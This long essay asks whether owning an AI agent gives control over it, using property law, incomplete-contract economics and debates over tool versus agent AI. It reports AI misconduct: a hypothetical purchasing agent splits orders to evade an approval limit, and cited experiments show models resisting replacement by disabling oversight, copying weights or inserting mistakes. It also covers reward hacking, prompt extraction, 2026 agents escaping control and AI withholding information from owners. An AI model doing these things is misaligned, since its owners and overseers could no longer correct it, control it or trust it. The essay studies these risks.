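# Whether owning a highly capable AI system means controlling it, and the alternatives to ownership as a basis for governance

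## What owning an AI system gives its owner

Current law treats an AI system as property. The company that builds a model may run, alter, license or delete it, and when the model causes harm, people hold that company or the customer who deployed it responsible. Most proposals for governing AI also start from ownership. They place duties on developers and users, assuming that a developer or user can make the system do what the duty requires. That assumption is safe for a spreadsheet program but less obviously safe for an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction at each step, because the agent chooses its own means and may choose ones its owner would have refused. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have begun to ask whether ownership still brings control as AI systems become more capable. Some propose replacing or supplementing ownership with other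 arrangements, from legal duties on AI conduct to contract and property rights for the systems themselves.

### The bundle of rights

Ownership is a bundle of legal rights over a thing. The standard list comes from A. M. Honoré's 1961 essay "Ownership", which sets out eleven "incidents", the legal features of an ordinary owner's position in any mature legal system. The owner has the right to possess the thing, to use it, to manage it (decide who else may use it and how), to take the income from it, and to dispose of its capital, which covers selling, consuming and destroying it. The owner is secure against having it taken away, can pass it on to successors, and holds it without an expiry date. Two of the incidents are burdens: the owner must not use the thing harmfully, and creditors can seize it for the owner's debts. The eleventh is residuary, so when a lease or other lesser interest ends,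 the rights it carried return to the owner. Honoré held that someone can lack a few of these incidents and still be the owner.

Philosophers disagree about which of these entitlements are essential, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* notes, and some reject the bundle altogether. *The Regulative Function of Property Rights*, a paper in Econ Journal Watch, instead describes ownership as a position of exclusive agenda-setting authority, in which only the owner decides what the thing is for. *‘Standard Jural Relations of Ownership’* keeps the bundle but uses the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld's terms to sort it into rights, privileges, powers and immunities, each of which has a counterpart in somebody else's legal position. For example, a privilege to use a machine means that other people have no legal complaint when the owner uses it, and a power to sell it means that the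 owner can transfer title to someone else.

Hohfeld's classification is the more useful one for AI because it shows that an owner's entitlements are always held against other people rather than the machine. Property law also does not guarantee that the machine will work.

### What there is to own

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) says that by default an AI system, like other software, belongs to whoever creates it, and the owner may prompt, copy, constrain, modify, limit or destroy it at will. This fairly describes how companies behave, but it doesn't specify what the owner holds. *Collective ownership of AI* (Furendal, 2024) points out that nobody owns machine learning as such; people own particular artefacts that rely on it. A working AI agent consists of several artefacts, which come under different bodies of law: the weights, which are the numbers that training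 produces and that determine how the model responds; the code that runs them; the servers on which the code runs; and the accounts (email, cloud, bank, supplier log-ins) through which the agent acts on the world.

Servers are ordinary physical property, though many firms rent them. Accounts are contracts with another company, which can close them. Copyright covers code written by people, but the legal status of the weights is less clear. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide to US law by lawyers at Sidley Austin, finds that no single intellectual property right covers an AI system. Weights are produced by training rather than by a human author, so copyright probably does not cover them, and bare numbers are unlikely to qualify for a patent. No US court had squarely decided the copyright question by mid-2026. WIPO's *Developing and protecting AI systems*, from the UN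 agency for intellectual property, also limits copyright to the code. Drazdauskas (2025), in *Artificial neural network as an object of legal relationships*, argues that trained weights can qualify for protection as databases, but only in some jurisdictions, and the United States has no such right.

An American developer is left with contract and trade secrecy. A trade secret lasts as long as its holder keeps it confidential, and it does not protect against a rival who discovers the same thing independently or by reverse engineering. A developer that publishes its weights therefore gives up its best legal ground for stopping others from using them and must rely on the licence terms.

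Many developers of open-weight models place few restrictions on their use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the 500 leading open-weight models had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, while 17.8% had custom licences that forbid certain uses. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that courts would enforce the custom terms. A licence permits something the licensor could otherwise forbid, so a developer with no copyright in the weights may have nothing to license. The terms might still hold as a contract, but a contract binds at most the people who dealt with the developer, not someone who got the weights from a third party.

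Henderson and Lemley also looked for cases and found, as of 2024, that developers had suspended accounts but that none had sued for money or an injunction, even where the facts were about as favourable as they could be. Almost all licences for open image generators contain terms that would rule out sexual images of people without their consent. Many users made such images anyway, and it was the San Francisco City Attorney who sued, not a developer. A single successful suit by a developer could change this position. For now, publishing a system is the clearest way for a developer to lose control of it, regardless of how capable the system is.

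### Legal control, practical control and answerability

In everyday use, "control" covers several different things. Legal control is the recognised right to decide what happens to an AI system. Practical control is the ability to direct, correct and stop it. Answerability means that an identifiable person or body must explain, pay or be punished when the system does harm.

A tool has no goals of its own, and people attribute its effects to its user or maker. Its owner normally has the right to decide how it is used, practical control over it, and liability for the harm it causes. A workshop that owns a circular saw, for example, may decide who uses it, can switch it off, and pays if it injures a visitor. The right to decide how the saw is used plainly comes with control over it, since the saw does nothing until somebody turns it on.

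Even with tools, ownership, legal control and practical control can be separated, but another person then has whatever the owner has lost. A thief has practical control of a stolen saw but no legal control. The economist Hodgson likewise distinguishes property, which consists of acknowledged rights granted by legitimate authority, from mere possession. Shareholders own a large company, but Furendal observes that its managers arguably hold the real control. Economists describe this as a gap between formal and real authority.

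Laws sometimes treat legal rights over an AI system as if they gave control of it. California's AI Transparency Act, as quoted by Henderson and Lemley, requires a company that licenses out a generative AI system to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the system's ability to label its output. The company can revoke the licence by letter, but if the licensee has the weights on its own machines, the model will keep running until the licensee shuts it down, voluntarily or under a court order.

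The owner of an AI agent may also lose practical control of it without any other person gaining that control. The law has long dealt with human agents, such as employees and brokers. They act for a person or body called the principal, and courts can impose orders and fines on both agent and principal because both are legal persons. A legal person is anything the law allows to hold rights or duties in its own name, which includes companies as well as human beings. An AI agent has a principal but is not a legal person. Salib and Goldstein note that AI systems have no rights or duties under current law, however capable they are, so a judge can neither order one to stop nor fine it.

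People therefore remain answerable for what an AI system does. Chambers advises that the legal analysis of unauthorised use of copyright works is the same whether a person or an AI agent performs the act, and that an agent which ignores a notice or gets round an access restriction may make things worse for its operator. An owner can lose some practical control of a system and still have full legal control and be fully answerable for it.

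### A firm that owns its buyer

Suppose a furniture maker owns an agent that buys its timber, glue and screws. The firm downloaded an open-weight model under a permissive licence, trained it further on its own purchasing records, and runs it on a rented server. The agent has an email address, log-ins at six suppliers and a company card. The firm has instructed it to keep the workshop stocked at the lowest cost, and a manager must approve any order above $5,000.

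| The firm's right | What a court can secure without the agent | What depends on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Access to the server and accounts, if another company wrongly withholds it | Orders that match what the firm wants |
| Modify | Freedom to retrain, without interference from others | Retraining that changes behaviour in real purchases as well as in tests |
| Exclude | Remedies against people who steal the firm's private data or its retrained weights | Keeping passwords, prices and instructions from outsiders |
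| Destroy | Freedom to delete, and official help if someone obstructs it | No further copies running elsewhere |
| Sell | Transfer of title and payment | Nothing, though the buyer then has the same problem |

Only the sale of the agent is purely a matter of law. The firm can have a secure right to use the agent and still not get what it wanted from it. If the agent splits a $12,000 timber order into three to avoid needing the manager's approval, nobody has infringed the firm's rights, but the firm has lost control of its purchasing and will still be billed for the timber.

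The same problem arises when the firm modifies the agent. The firm can retrain the agent until it no longer splits orders in any test, but then has to trust that the tests resemble an ordinary working day. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models introduced subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable oversight, or tried to copy what they took to be their own weights to another server. The researchers constructed these situations for the experiments, so the results show that a model can resist correction, but not how often a purchasing agent would.

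The right to exclude is weaker for an AI agent than for a saw, because outsiders can talk to the agent. Chambers lists prompt-extraction attacks, in which someone words messages to make a model disclose its instructions, among the leaks that holders of AI trade secrets have to guard against. A timber merchant could similarly coax a firm's top price out of the firm's own agent. The firm might win damages if it could prove what happened, but the merchant would still know the price.

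Destroying the agent is simple while its only running copy is on the rented server, since the firm can end the rental or have the server company wipe the disk. It would be harder if the agent had used the company card to rent a second machine. Salib and Goldstein expect that police and other authorities would side with an owner whose system resisted shutdown. They are surely right, and that support would help a good deal. Even if a judge cannot command the agent, the judge can order the bank to freeze the card, the server company to cut the connection, and the suppliers to cancel the log-ins. The owner's legal control gives it practical control through these businesses for as long as the agent needs them.

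### Low-, moderate- and high-power systems

Claims about ownership that hold at one level of AI capability may fail at another. Salib and Goldstein distinguish three levels in a game-theoretic model of conflict between humans and AI systems. Humans can reliably control low-power systems, however much the systems' interests conflict with theirs. High-power systems could reliably overpower humanity if they chose to. Moderate-power systems fall in a very wide band between the two, roughly human-level with large error bars in both directions. They have some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk in an all-out conflict. Salib and Goldstein concentrate on moderate-power systems because they think law can make a difference there. They consider low-power systems too weak to worry about and high-power systems too strong for law to do much about.

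The scale measures a system's position relative to human control, so a high test score alone does not move it up. Salib and Goldstein suggest that even a superintelligent system might stay in the middle band if it could still gain from trading with people.

The paper places today's systems in the low band because if GPT-4 misbehaves, it can be "turned off instantly". This is weak evidence about the newest agents, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and mostly answered questions. The example also covers only part of practical control, because a firm that can stop a system may still be poor at directing it. The furniture maker's agent may be low-power, in that the firm can stop it at any time, and still spend the morning buying the wrong timber. The definition also concerns what humans can control, which is broader than what the owner can control. A developer that has published a weak model cannot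 switch off the copies on other people's computers, although those people can.

### Who should own AI

A separate, older debate is about who should own AI systems. Furendal contrasts private ownership, in which agents outside the state hold the property rights, with collective ownership, in which the state or another publicly controlled body holds them. Ownership is now mostly private. By Furendal's figures, companies released 108 foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other applications are built) in 2023, while academia released 28. His alternatives range from publicly funded research on the scale of the Apollo programme to citizens' funds that hold shares in AI companies to nationalisation.

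Furendal gives two arguments for public ownership. The first is that justice requires companies to share what they earn from models trained on a common stock of human culture and data. He concedes that taxes or a basic income might achieve this without a change of owner. The second, which he finds stronger, is that AI companies could become powerful enough to undermine the democratic institutions that are supposed to regulate them. He answers the usual objection, that public ownership would slow innovation, by arguing that the right pace of progress should itself be decided democratically. He also accepts that a state could abuse its ownership if it is not democratically controlled.

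The argument does not depend on how capable the AI is. It relies on what Furendal calls a common assumption, that ownership matters because it confers control. He considers how people might separate ownership from control, as when managers run a company that shareholders own, but not whether the AI system itself might do so. Collective ownership leaves that question open, because a ministry that bought the furniture maker would have the same rights over the purchasing agent and the same difficulty with the split timber orders. A public owner might spend more on testing, or decide not to deploy an agent it could not direct. Those choices could improve its practical control considerably, but a private owner could make them too.

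## Conceptual arguments over whether highly capable AI can remain a tool

The furniture maker's trouble with split timber orders began when it gave its purchasing model log-ins and a company card. It could instead have asked the model to recommend orders and had a manager place them. The model would then have been a tool, and owning it would have brought control over purchasing. Some writers argue that AI can remain a tool however capable it becomes. Critics reply that competition favours systems that act on their own, or that a sufficiently capable system will not behave like a tool.

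### Bryson's case for servants

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) stated the tool view bluntly in *Robots Should Be Slaves*. By "slaves" she meant "servants you own", not people in bondage. By "robot" she meant any artificial system in the real world that turns perception into action, including a program that buys timber over the internet.

Bryson argues that servants are useful provided nobody is dehumanised, that a robot can be a servant without being a person, and that people may rightly own robots. She also argues that it would be wrong to let people believe their robots are persons, because they would then spend on machines the time and money they owe to each other, and would blame machines for human decisions. These claims rest on the premise that people design, make and operate every robot, and determine its goals either directly or by specifying how it learns. Bryson concludes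 that responsibility for a robot should work as it does for any other tool. The operator is responsible for any damage, and can sue the manufacturer if bad workmanship caused it.

One of Bryson's examples is an unstaffed railway station. When a train fails to make its scheduled stop early on a Sunday, nobody is there to apologise or to find the passengers a taxi. The company has saved on wages, but it has lowered its responsibility to passengers from what a person could reasonably do to what a ticket machine can do. Bryson expects any organisation that can blame its robots to lower its responsibility in the same way.

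One objection is that a machine with a mind like a person's might have moral claims that would make owning it wrong. Bryson answers that builders have a duty to make only robots to which their owners owe nothing. Such robots would be mass-produced, continuously backed up, incapable of suffering and preferably not human in shape, so that nobody would hesitate over whether to save a robot or a person from a fire. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, she goes further, arguing that researchers cannot discover AI's proper moral standing because societies construct both their machines and their ethics. With Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant (2017), she also argued against legal personhood for AI.

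The premise about goals supports Bryson's view of responsibility better than it supports a claim about control. Someone decided to train and deploy the furniture maker's agent, and that is a good reason to hold them responsible. But a developer who chooses a training process hasn't chosen everything the trained system will do. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls the idea that AI cannot have its own goals "absolute nonsense" and adds that researchers can easily produce systems with goals that nobody gave them. Bryson's premise is compatible with this because she allows for indirect influence, but influence that indirect may not help an owner control the system day to day.

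### Control without treating AI as a species

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can and should keep control of AI as a tool, and that this requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that decides its own future. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI "normal" does not imply that its effects will be minor.

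Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Greater capability may give AI systems power, and power may lead to a loss of control, so people can intervene at either step. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that capable systems will acquire power, and they concentrate on alignment, which means matching the systems' goals to people's. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent AI systems from gaining power as they become more capable.

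Most of their methods come from ordinary engineering. A firm can give a system only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, monitor it for unexpected behaviour, or install circuit breakers that halt operations past a set threshold. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can monitor more capable ones. None of this requires a person to approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a requirement would either become a formality or lose out to a less safe competitor. In the furniture maker's case, a daily spending limit at the bank would have blocked the $12,000 timber order however the agent divided it.

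Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has two further premises. The first is that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people using AI, except in a few tasks such as chess where speed matters a great deal. The second is that organisations will give a system consequential work only after it has done well at less important work. For example, a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would be withdrawn from use long before it could take over a factory. Their analysis excludes military AI.

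*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that comparing AI with people who use AI favors the human side almost by construction, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement on that side. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, argued until at least 2017 that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone, but according to the reply, the human had become useless by about 2013. Speed does not explain every case in which AI outperforms people. In predicting protein structures, people had plateaued at about 40% accuracy, and the AlphaFold system reached about 90%.

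This weakens the premise about human ability but leaves the argument about access mostly intact. A bank limit works even on an agent far better at purchasing than the manager. It fails if the agent is good enough at getting round limits, or if the firm never sets one. According to the reply, AI companies racing each other are likely not to set one. Scott Alexander, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, also denies that control can be enough without alignment.

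Narayanan and Kapoor have since made their claim more conditional. In September 2026, after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their companies' control, they returned to it in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They maintain that known methods would have prevented the most prominent incident. But they write that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem, and that people will control more capable agents only if they invest enough in ways to do so. In 2025 they expected market forces to be the main thing making companies careful, with regulation in support. They now ask for standards of organisational governance, and for policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

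### Tools, agents and services

Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building advanced AI as a tool rather than an agent in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of a research group that expected advanced AI to be an agent and worked on making its goals safe. His model was Google Maps, which plans a route better than a driver can, displays it and takes no further action. In his scheme, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool reports it, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, and a person decides. Karnofsky thought such a tool could be extremely intelligent without being dangerous in the way an agent might be.

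The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools. His commercial argument is that having a person read and approve each recommendation is slow and expensive, so firms that let their systems act will outcompete firms that don't. His technical argument is that learning and reasoning themselves involve actions, such as choosing which data to collect, which calculation to run next and when to look something up. A system that can make these choices should become more intelligent than one that cannot. If Branwen is right, people who insist on tools will have systems that are less capable as well as less convenient.

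Eric Drexler, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) whether high capability requires a single agent. AI development already consists of separate tasks that developers can automate one by one. Drexler expected this to produce many services, each with a bounded task and bounded resources, including some that develop new services. Together they could do whatever a general-purpose agent could, so people wouldn't need to build such an agent to get the benefits, though they still might.

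In the years after 2012, Karnofsky's picture fitted most AI systems that people used, though perhaps for a reason that gave it little support. Aguirre observes that general AI stayed tool-like largely because it was not competent enough for anyone to trust it with complicated actions. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 20-step task about 54% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will complete the task about 98% of the time, and a firm has much less reason to pay someone to check each step.

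By 2026 this obstacle had shrunk considerably. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are usually skeptical of claims about AI capabilities, examined one from Google with three colleagues in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that continues their essay. Google had claimed that a few dozen AI subagents built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They found this misleading because the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines, and Google did not disclose how many attempts the work took or what it counted as human intervention. Even so, they accepted that the demonstration adds to growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no human help on certain kinds of task.

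Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents still makes sense in 2026, but it now describes how someone has set up a model more than the model itself. The furniture maker could turn a question-answering model into an agent in an afternoon by adding a wrapper, which is software that passes the model's output to other programs and feeds back the results.

Branwen's commercial prediction has held up well, although agents have not entirely replaced tools, since people still ask chatbots plenty of questions. The technical prediction is harder to judge because today's agents learned much of what they know by predicting text, which involves no choice of action, and then improved through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system's successful attempts.

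Drexler's proposal has had mixed results. Google's subagents had specialised roles, including one that looked for cheating, and so were much like a set of services. But they formed one system with one large goal, and by Google's account nobody guided it during the final run. In the best-known incident of 2026, OpenAI expected its agents to work independently in separate test environments, but they found a way to divide the work and share discoveries, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Bounded services therefore need somebody to enforce their limits.

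### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre accepts much of Branwen's account of where competition leads and concludes that governments should stop it from getting there. He defines artificial general intelligence by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system can be strong in one or two of these and remain manageable. A Go program plays at a superhuman level without help, but it only plays Go. A chatbot can discuss almost anything and still leave its user to act. A system with all three properties at or above the level of top human experts would be dangerous, because it could replace people wholesale and nobody could reliably predict or stop it.

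His account of unpredictability explains why the combination matters. Nobody can predict a top chess program's next move, since anyone who could would be able to beat it, but everybody knows it will be a chess move. With a general system, people may fail to predict what kind of task it will take on, how it will do it, and what the result will be. If the system is also autonomous, nobody checks the result before it takes effect.

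Aguirre wants what he also calls Tool AI instead of AGI. It would combine narrow systems with general ones that perform at about an average human level, under guaranteed control. He thinks such tools could deliver most of what people hope for from AI, including advances in medicine and science. To keep developers from building the triple combination, he proposes that governments track the computing power used for AI, cap it for training and operation, and license the riskiest systems only with strong guarantees of safety. Companies whose systems combine all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had been careful, while more limited systems would get safe harbours. In a later essay, "Control Inversion", he argues that superintelligent agents would absorb their owners' power rather than add to it.

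The proposal's main drawback is that it gives up whatever AGI might have done that tools could not. It also needs an international agreement and someone able to enforce it. Aguirre thinks enforcement is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Kapoor and Narayanan disagree. They argue that nuclear non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known and rivals can match the leading systems within months. They would focus instead on making society resilient to misuse. The disagreement is largely about whether restricting chips can limit AI as effectively as restricting enriched uranium limits nuclear weapons, and it should be possible to make progress on that question without first settling what intelligence is.

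Autonomy is harder to withhold than intelligence or generality. A cap on computing power limits how capable a system becomes and how fast it runs, but autonomy is easy to add because, as Aguirre notes, wrappers can turn language models into agents. A developer could in good faith publish a general, intelligent and largely passive model, and thousands of users could then make it autonomous, as the furniture maker did with the model it downloaded. Aguirre's limits therefore have to bind users as well as developers, or keep intelligence and generality low enough that added autonomy does little harm.

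### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a very intelligent AI without agency, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it. Its world model would generate theories to account for the data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. It would not try to please its users or imitate them, and it would state how uncertain its answers were. Their proposal is closer to Karnofsky's tool than to Aguirre's, since they do not want to stop at human-level ability.

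The design also allows for a world that already contains agents. A Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail by estimating how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm, and blocking the action if the probability is above a threshold. The estimate is an average over theories:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose the purchasing agent wants to pay a new timber merchant in advance. Given the data, there is a 90% chance that the merchant is genuine, in which case the risk of serious loss is 1%, and a 10% chance that it is a fraud, in which case the risk is 80%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 9%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would block the payment. An agent that considered only the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 1% and pay.

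The 2025 paper is a research plan, so its case for safety rests on the design, not on trials of a finished system. Training might still produce a system that pursues goals. An agent that searches hard enough for actions the guardrail will approve may find some that it approves by mistake. Anyone with access could build a wrapper that repeatedly asks a Scientist AI which action would best achieve some end and carries out the answers. Branwen's technical argument also applies. A fair test would train an agent and a Scientist AI with similar computing power and compare their capabilities. If the gap is small, governments could ask companies to give up agency at the highest levels of capability without losing much else.

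### Fact, design choice or legal convention

Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what makes something a tool. Karnofsky and Bengio treat it mainly as a fact about how the system works, namely whether it pursues goals. On this view, even a brilliant system could rank low on Salib and Goldstein's scale of power, because a system without goals has no reason to escape. But Aguirre warns that it is enormously hard to tell from outside what a system's inner goals are. Adding a software wrapper can also quickly change whether the system pursues goals. An inspector would therefore have to examine the whole deployment, including accounts and permissions, more than once.

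Aguirre, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Bryson in her account of builders' duties, put more weight on design. In this view, people make a system a tool through what they build and what access they grant, and they must keep doing so. This fits the evidence of 2026 better, since the same model can serve as a tool in one firm and an agent in another. But one developer's choice does not alone determine whether AI remains a tool when customers and competitors are choosing too.

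Bryson's view of responsibility differs from the others because the law could adopt it as a convention. A court can hold the furniture maker liable for its agent's purchases whether the agent behaves like a saw or like a wayward employee. Bryson addresses both what robots are and how people should treat them, and the law could follow her answer to the second question even if her answer to the first is wrong. The convention would make owners answerable for their systems without giving them any more practical control.

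Keeping AI a tool also doesn't guarantee that a person is really deciding. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI systems. An AI that only gives advice passes Karnofsky's test, but if the chief executive always takes the advice, the company does whatever the tool it owns recommends.

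| What makes it a tool | Low-power systems | Moderate-power systems | High-power systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact about the system | The owner can treat bad behaviour as a fault, and stop and repair the system | Somebody must verify that the system pursues no goals of its own, and an error could let it escape | A system able to choose to overpower people is not a tool, and ownership gives no assurance of control |
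| A design choice | The owner can add or remove autonomy cheaply | Developers and users must keep to limits while competitors are tempted to drop them | A single lapse could be irreversible, so the safe choice is not to build the system |
| A legal convention | The owner pays for harm and can prevent a repetition | The owner pays for harm but may be unable to prevent it | The owner is liable on paper, but no court order could restrain the system |

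In practice, the answers differ most for moderately powerful systems, whose owners may be unable to prevent the harm they have to pay for. For these systems, legal rules can reinforce a design choice. A company that faces strict liability for an autonomous general agent, but has a safe harbour for a bounded one, has a financial reason to build the bounded one. Aguirre intends his liability rules to work this way. The incentive weakens once the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay, because any further damage costs its owners nothing more.

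## Economic models of when an owner's authority stops being real

The furniture maker's instructions to its purchasing agent set an approval limit but did not cover orders split to stay under it. Economists call an agreement with gaps like this an incomplete contract, and since the 1980s they have used the idea to explain why ownership matters. Their models also help show when an owner's right to decide is worth something and when it is not.

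### What the contract leaves open

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract spells out, and residual rights, which cover everything else. Nobody can foresee and describe every situation in a contract, and Grossman and Hart say that the owner decides in the situations left out. In their example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a set number of copies of a book and then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't provide for one, so whoever owns the press decides whether to run it.

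The two sides can still bargain, and in the model they always agree on a second run if it is worth having. Ownership affects how they share the profit, and therefore how much each invests beforehand. Suppose the publisher could spend $6,000 on promotion that would make a second run worth $10,000. A publisher that owned the press would keep the whole $10,000, so it would pay for the promotion. If the printer owned the press and bargaining split the gain equally, the publisher would expect only $5,000 and would not spend the $6,000. But a printer who no longer owns the press has less reason to invest in the business, so the best owner is the one whose ownership distorts both sides' investments least.

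Grossman and Hart "virtually define ownership as the power to exercise control", so their owner has both the right and the power to choose how to use the asset. Treating the two as one is harmless for a printing press, which does nothing until somebody runs it, but an AI agent fills the gaps in its instructions itself. The furniture maker had the residual right to decide whether the agent could split orders, but the agent had already split one before anyone thought of the question.

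Grossman and Hart also assume that buying an asset gives the buyer no new information about it, and that a company can audit an independent supplier as thoroughly as a subsidiary. This fits AI fairly well, because a firm does not learn what a model will do by owning its weights. The one exception they allow is that the right to audit may itself be a residual right. The owner of a model may then inspect it in ways that a customer who only rents access cannot.

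### Training as an incomplete contract

The economics of principals and agents, which the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses in *Governing AI Agents*, can describe how developers instruct AI systems. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a contract with a reward function, the rule that scores a system's actions during training. Developers leave gaps in reward functions for much the same reasons that lawyers leave them in contracts. Neither group can think of everything, covering more cases costs money, and some of what they care about is hard to measure. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such errors as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If they are right, an owner should expect later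 reward functions to have gaps too.

A system is weakly strategic if its reward differs from what people want and it pursues the reward anyway. A strongly strategic system would go further and protect its goals by manipulating people, changing its own reward or evading shutdown. The boat-racing program was weakly strategic, and its developers could simply have changed the scoring.

For weakly strategic systems, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a remedy that economists call "selling the firm to the agent". A principal who cannot specify good decisions may do best to sell the business to the person making them, who will gain from good decisions and bear the losses from bad ones. Applied to AI, this means rewarding the system for the results of the whole enterprise instead of one task, without transferring legal title. The furniture maker would train its agent on profits, late deliveries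 and returned chairs as well as the price of timber.

They also use a result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom about jobs in which some tasks are easier to measure than others. A school that pays teachers by test scores encourages them to neglect whatever the test leaves out, and may do better with a flat salary. Likewise, a firm that can measure the price of timber well but its quality poorly might get better timber by offering a smaller reward for low prices.

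Neither remedy helps much if the agent resists being changed. When a contract turns out to require the wrong thing, a party that benefits from its terms can demand payment to change them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an owner might similarly have to "buy out" a strongly strategic system before retraining it. The owner could avoid this by making the agent uncertain about its own reward, so that it values human correction as information. The owner could also treat an agent's willingness to ask for guidance as a sign that their goals match, since a misaligned agent loses more by being corrected. But an agent could exploit this by asking about trivial purchases and not about important ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield presented these ideas as speculative in 2018.

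"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" mainly argues that human contracts work because law and custom fill the gaps. It gives the example of a worker paid for every box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. A human buyer would also have understood that placing three $4,000 orders defeats the purpose of a $5,000 limit per order.

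Today's language models have learned a lot about such customs from human writing, and many could probably explain what is wrong with splitting the order. But knowing the custom is only part of what keeps the worker away from the vase. The worker would also feel ashamed and could lose wages in court, whereas an AI agent has no wages and, as far as anyone knows, no shame.

### Formal and real authority

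*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Grossman and Hart had joined the two. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will usually let it stand if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things. He then has real authority but no formal authority.

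In their model, a principal and an agent choose one project from several, or none. At first neither can tell the projects apart, and at least one project is bad enough that neither would choose at random. Making an effort gives the principal a probability E of learning what every project is worth, and gives the agent a probability e. The principal gets a payoff of B from her own favourite project and αB from the agent's favourite, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well his favourite serves her.

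If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite and gets B. If only the agent is informed, she accepts his proposal and gets αB, since anything above zero is better than doing nothing. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Her expected payoff, before subtracting the cost of her effort, is

EB + (1 − E)eαB

and the agent in effect decides with probability (1 − E)e.

Suppose the best timber deal in a given week is worth 100 to the furniture maker. The manager and the agent each study the market well enough to know the best deal half the time, independently of each other, and the agent's favourite deal is worth 80% of the best one. So E = e = 0.5 and α = 0.8. The firm's expected payoff is 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 80 = 70, and the agent decides 25% of the time.

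A year later, the agent has become much better at its job and the manager has largely stopped looking. With E = 0.05 and e = 0.95, the firm's payoff rises to 77.2 and the agent decides 90% of the time. The firm has given up nearly all its real authority over timber, though its legal position hasn't changed, and it is better off even before counting the manager's saved hours.

The risk is that α may change too. If an update to the model or a change in the market reduces α to 0.2, the firm's payoff falls to 23.05, whereas it would have been 59.5 if the manager were still informed half the time. A manager who knows the market one week in twenty will also find it hard to notice that the agent's choices have become worse.

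The owner may not be able to solve this by being more attentive. A human agent works to find projects because he hopes to see his favourite adopted, and he has less reason to try if a well-informed boss often overrules him. Aghion and Tirole show that it can therefore be worth giving up some control to encourage the agent's initiative. An AI agent may not need this encouragement, since its effort depends on how developers trained it and how much computing power its owner pays for.

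Communication is more worrying. Aghion and Tirole find that when the principal's and agent's interests differ enough, the agent may tell the principal less if she has formal authority, because he fears she will use the information to overrule him. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield extend the point to strongly strategic AI. Such a system would care about what its owner knows as well as whether she has an off switch. She would depend on the system for the information she needs to use the switch well, and it could have a reason to withhold that information.

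Aghion and Tirole list several other conditions that give subordinates real authority, including overloaded bosses, urgent decisions and having more than one superior. A firm whose agent places hundreds of orders a day, some within seconds of a price change, has created at least the first two.

### An owner without a veto

The formula assumes that an informed principal can overrule the agent. Aghion and Tirole also consider an agent who holds an irrevocable right to decide. He then picks his favourite project whenever he is informed, and the principal's choice prevails only when she is informed and he isn't. On the model's other assumptions, her payoff before effort costs becomes

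eαB + (1 − e)EB

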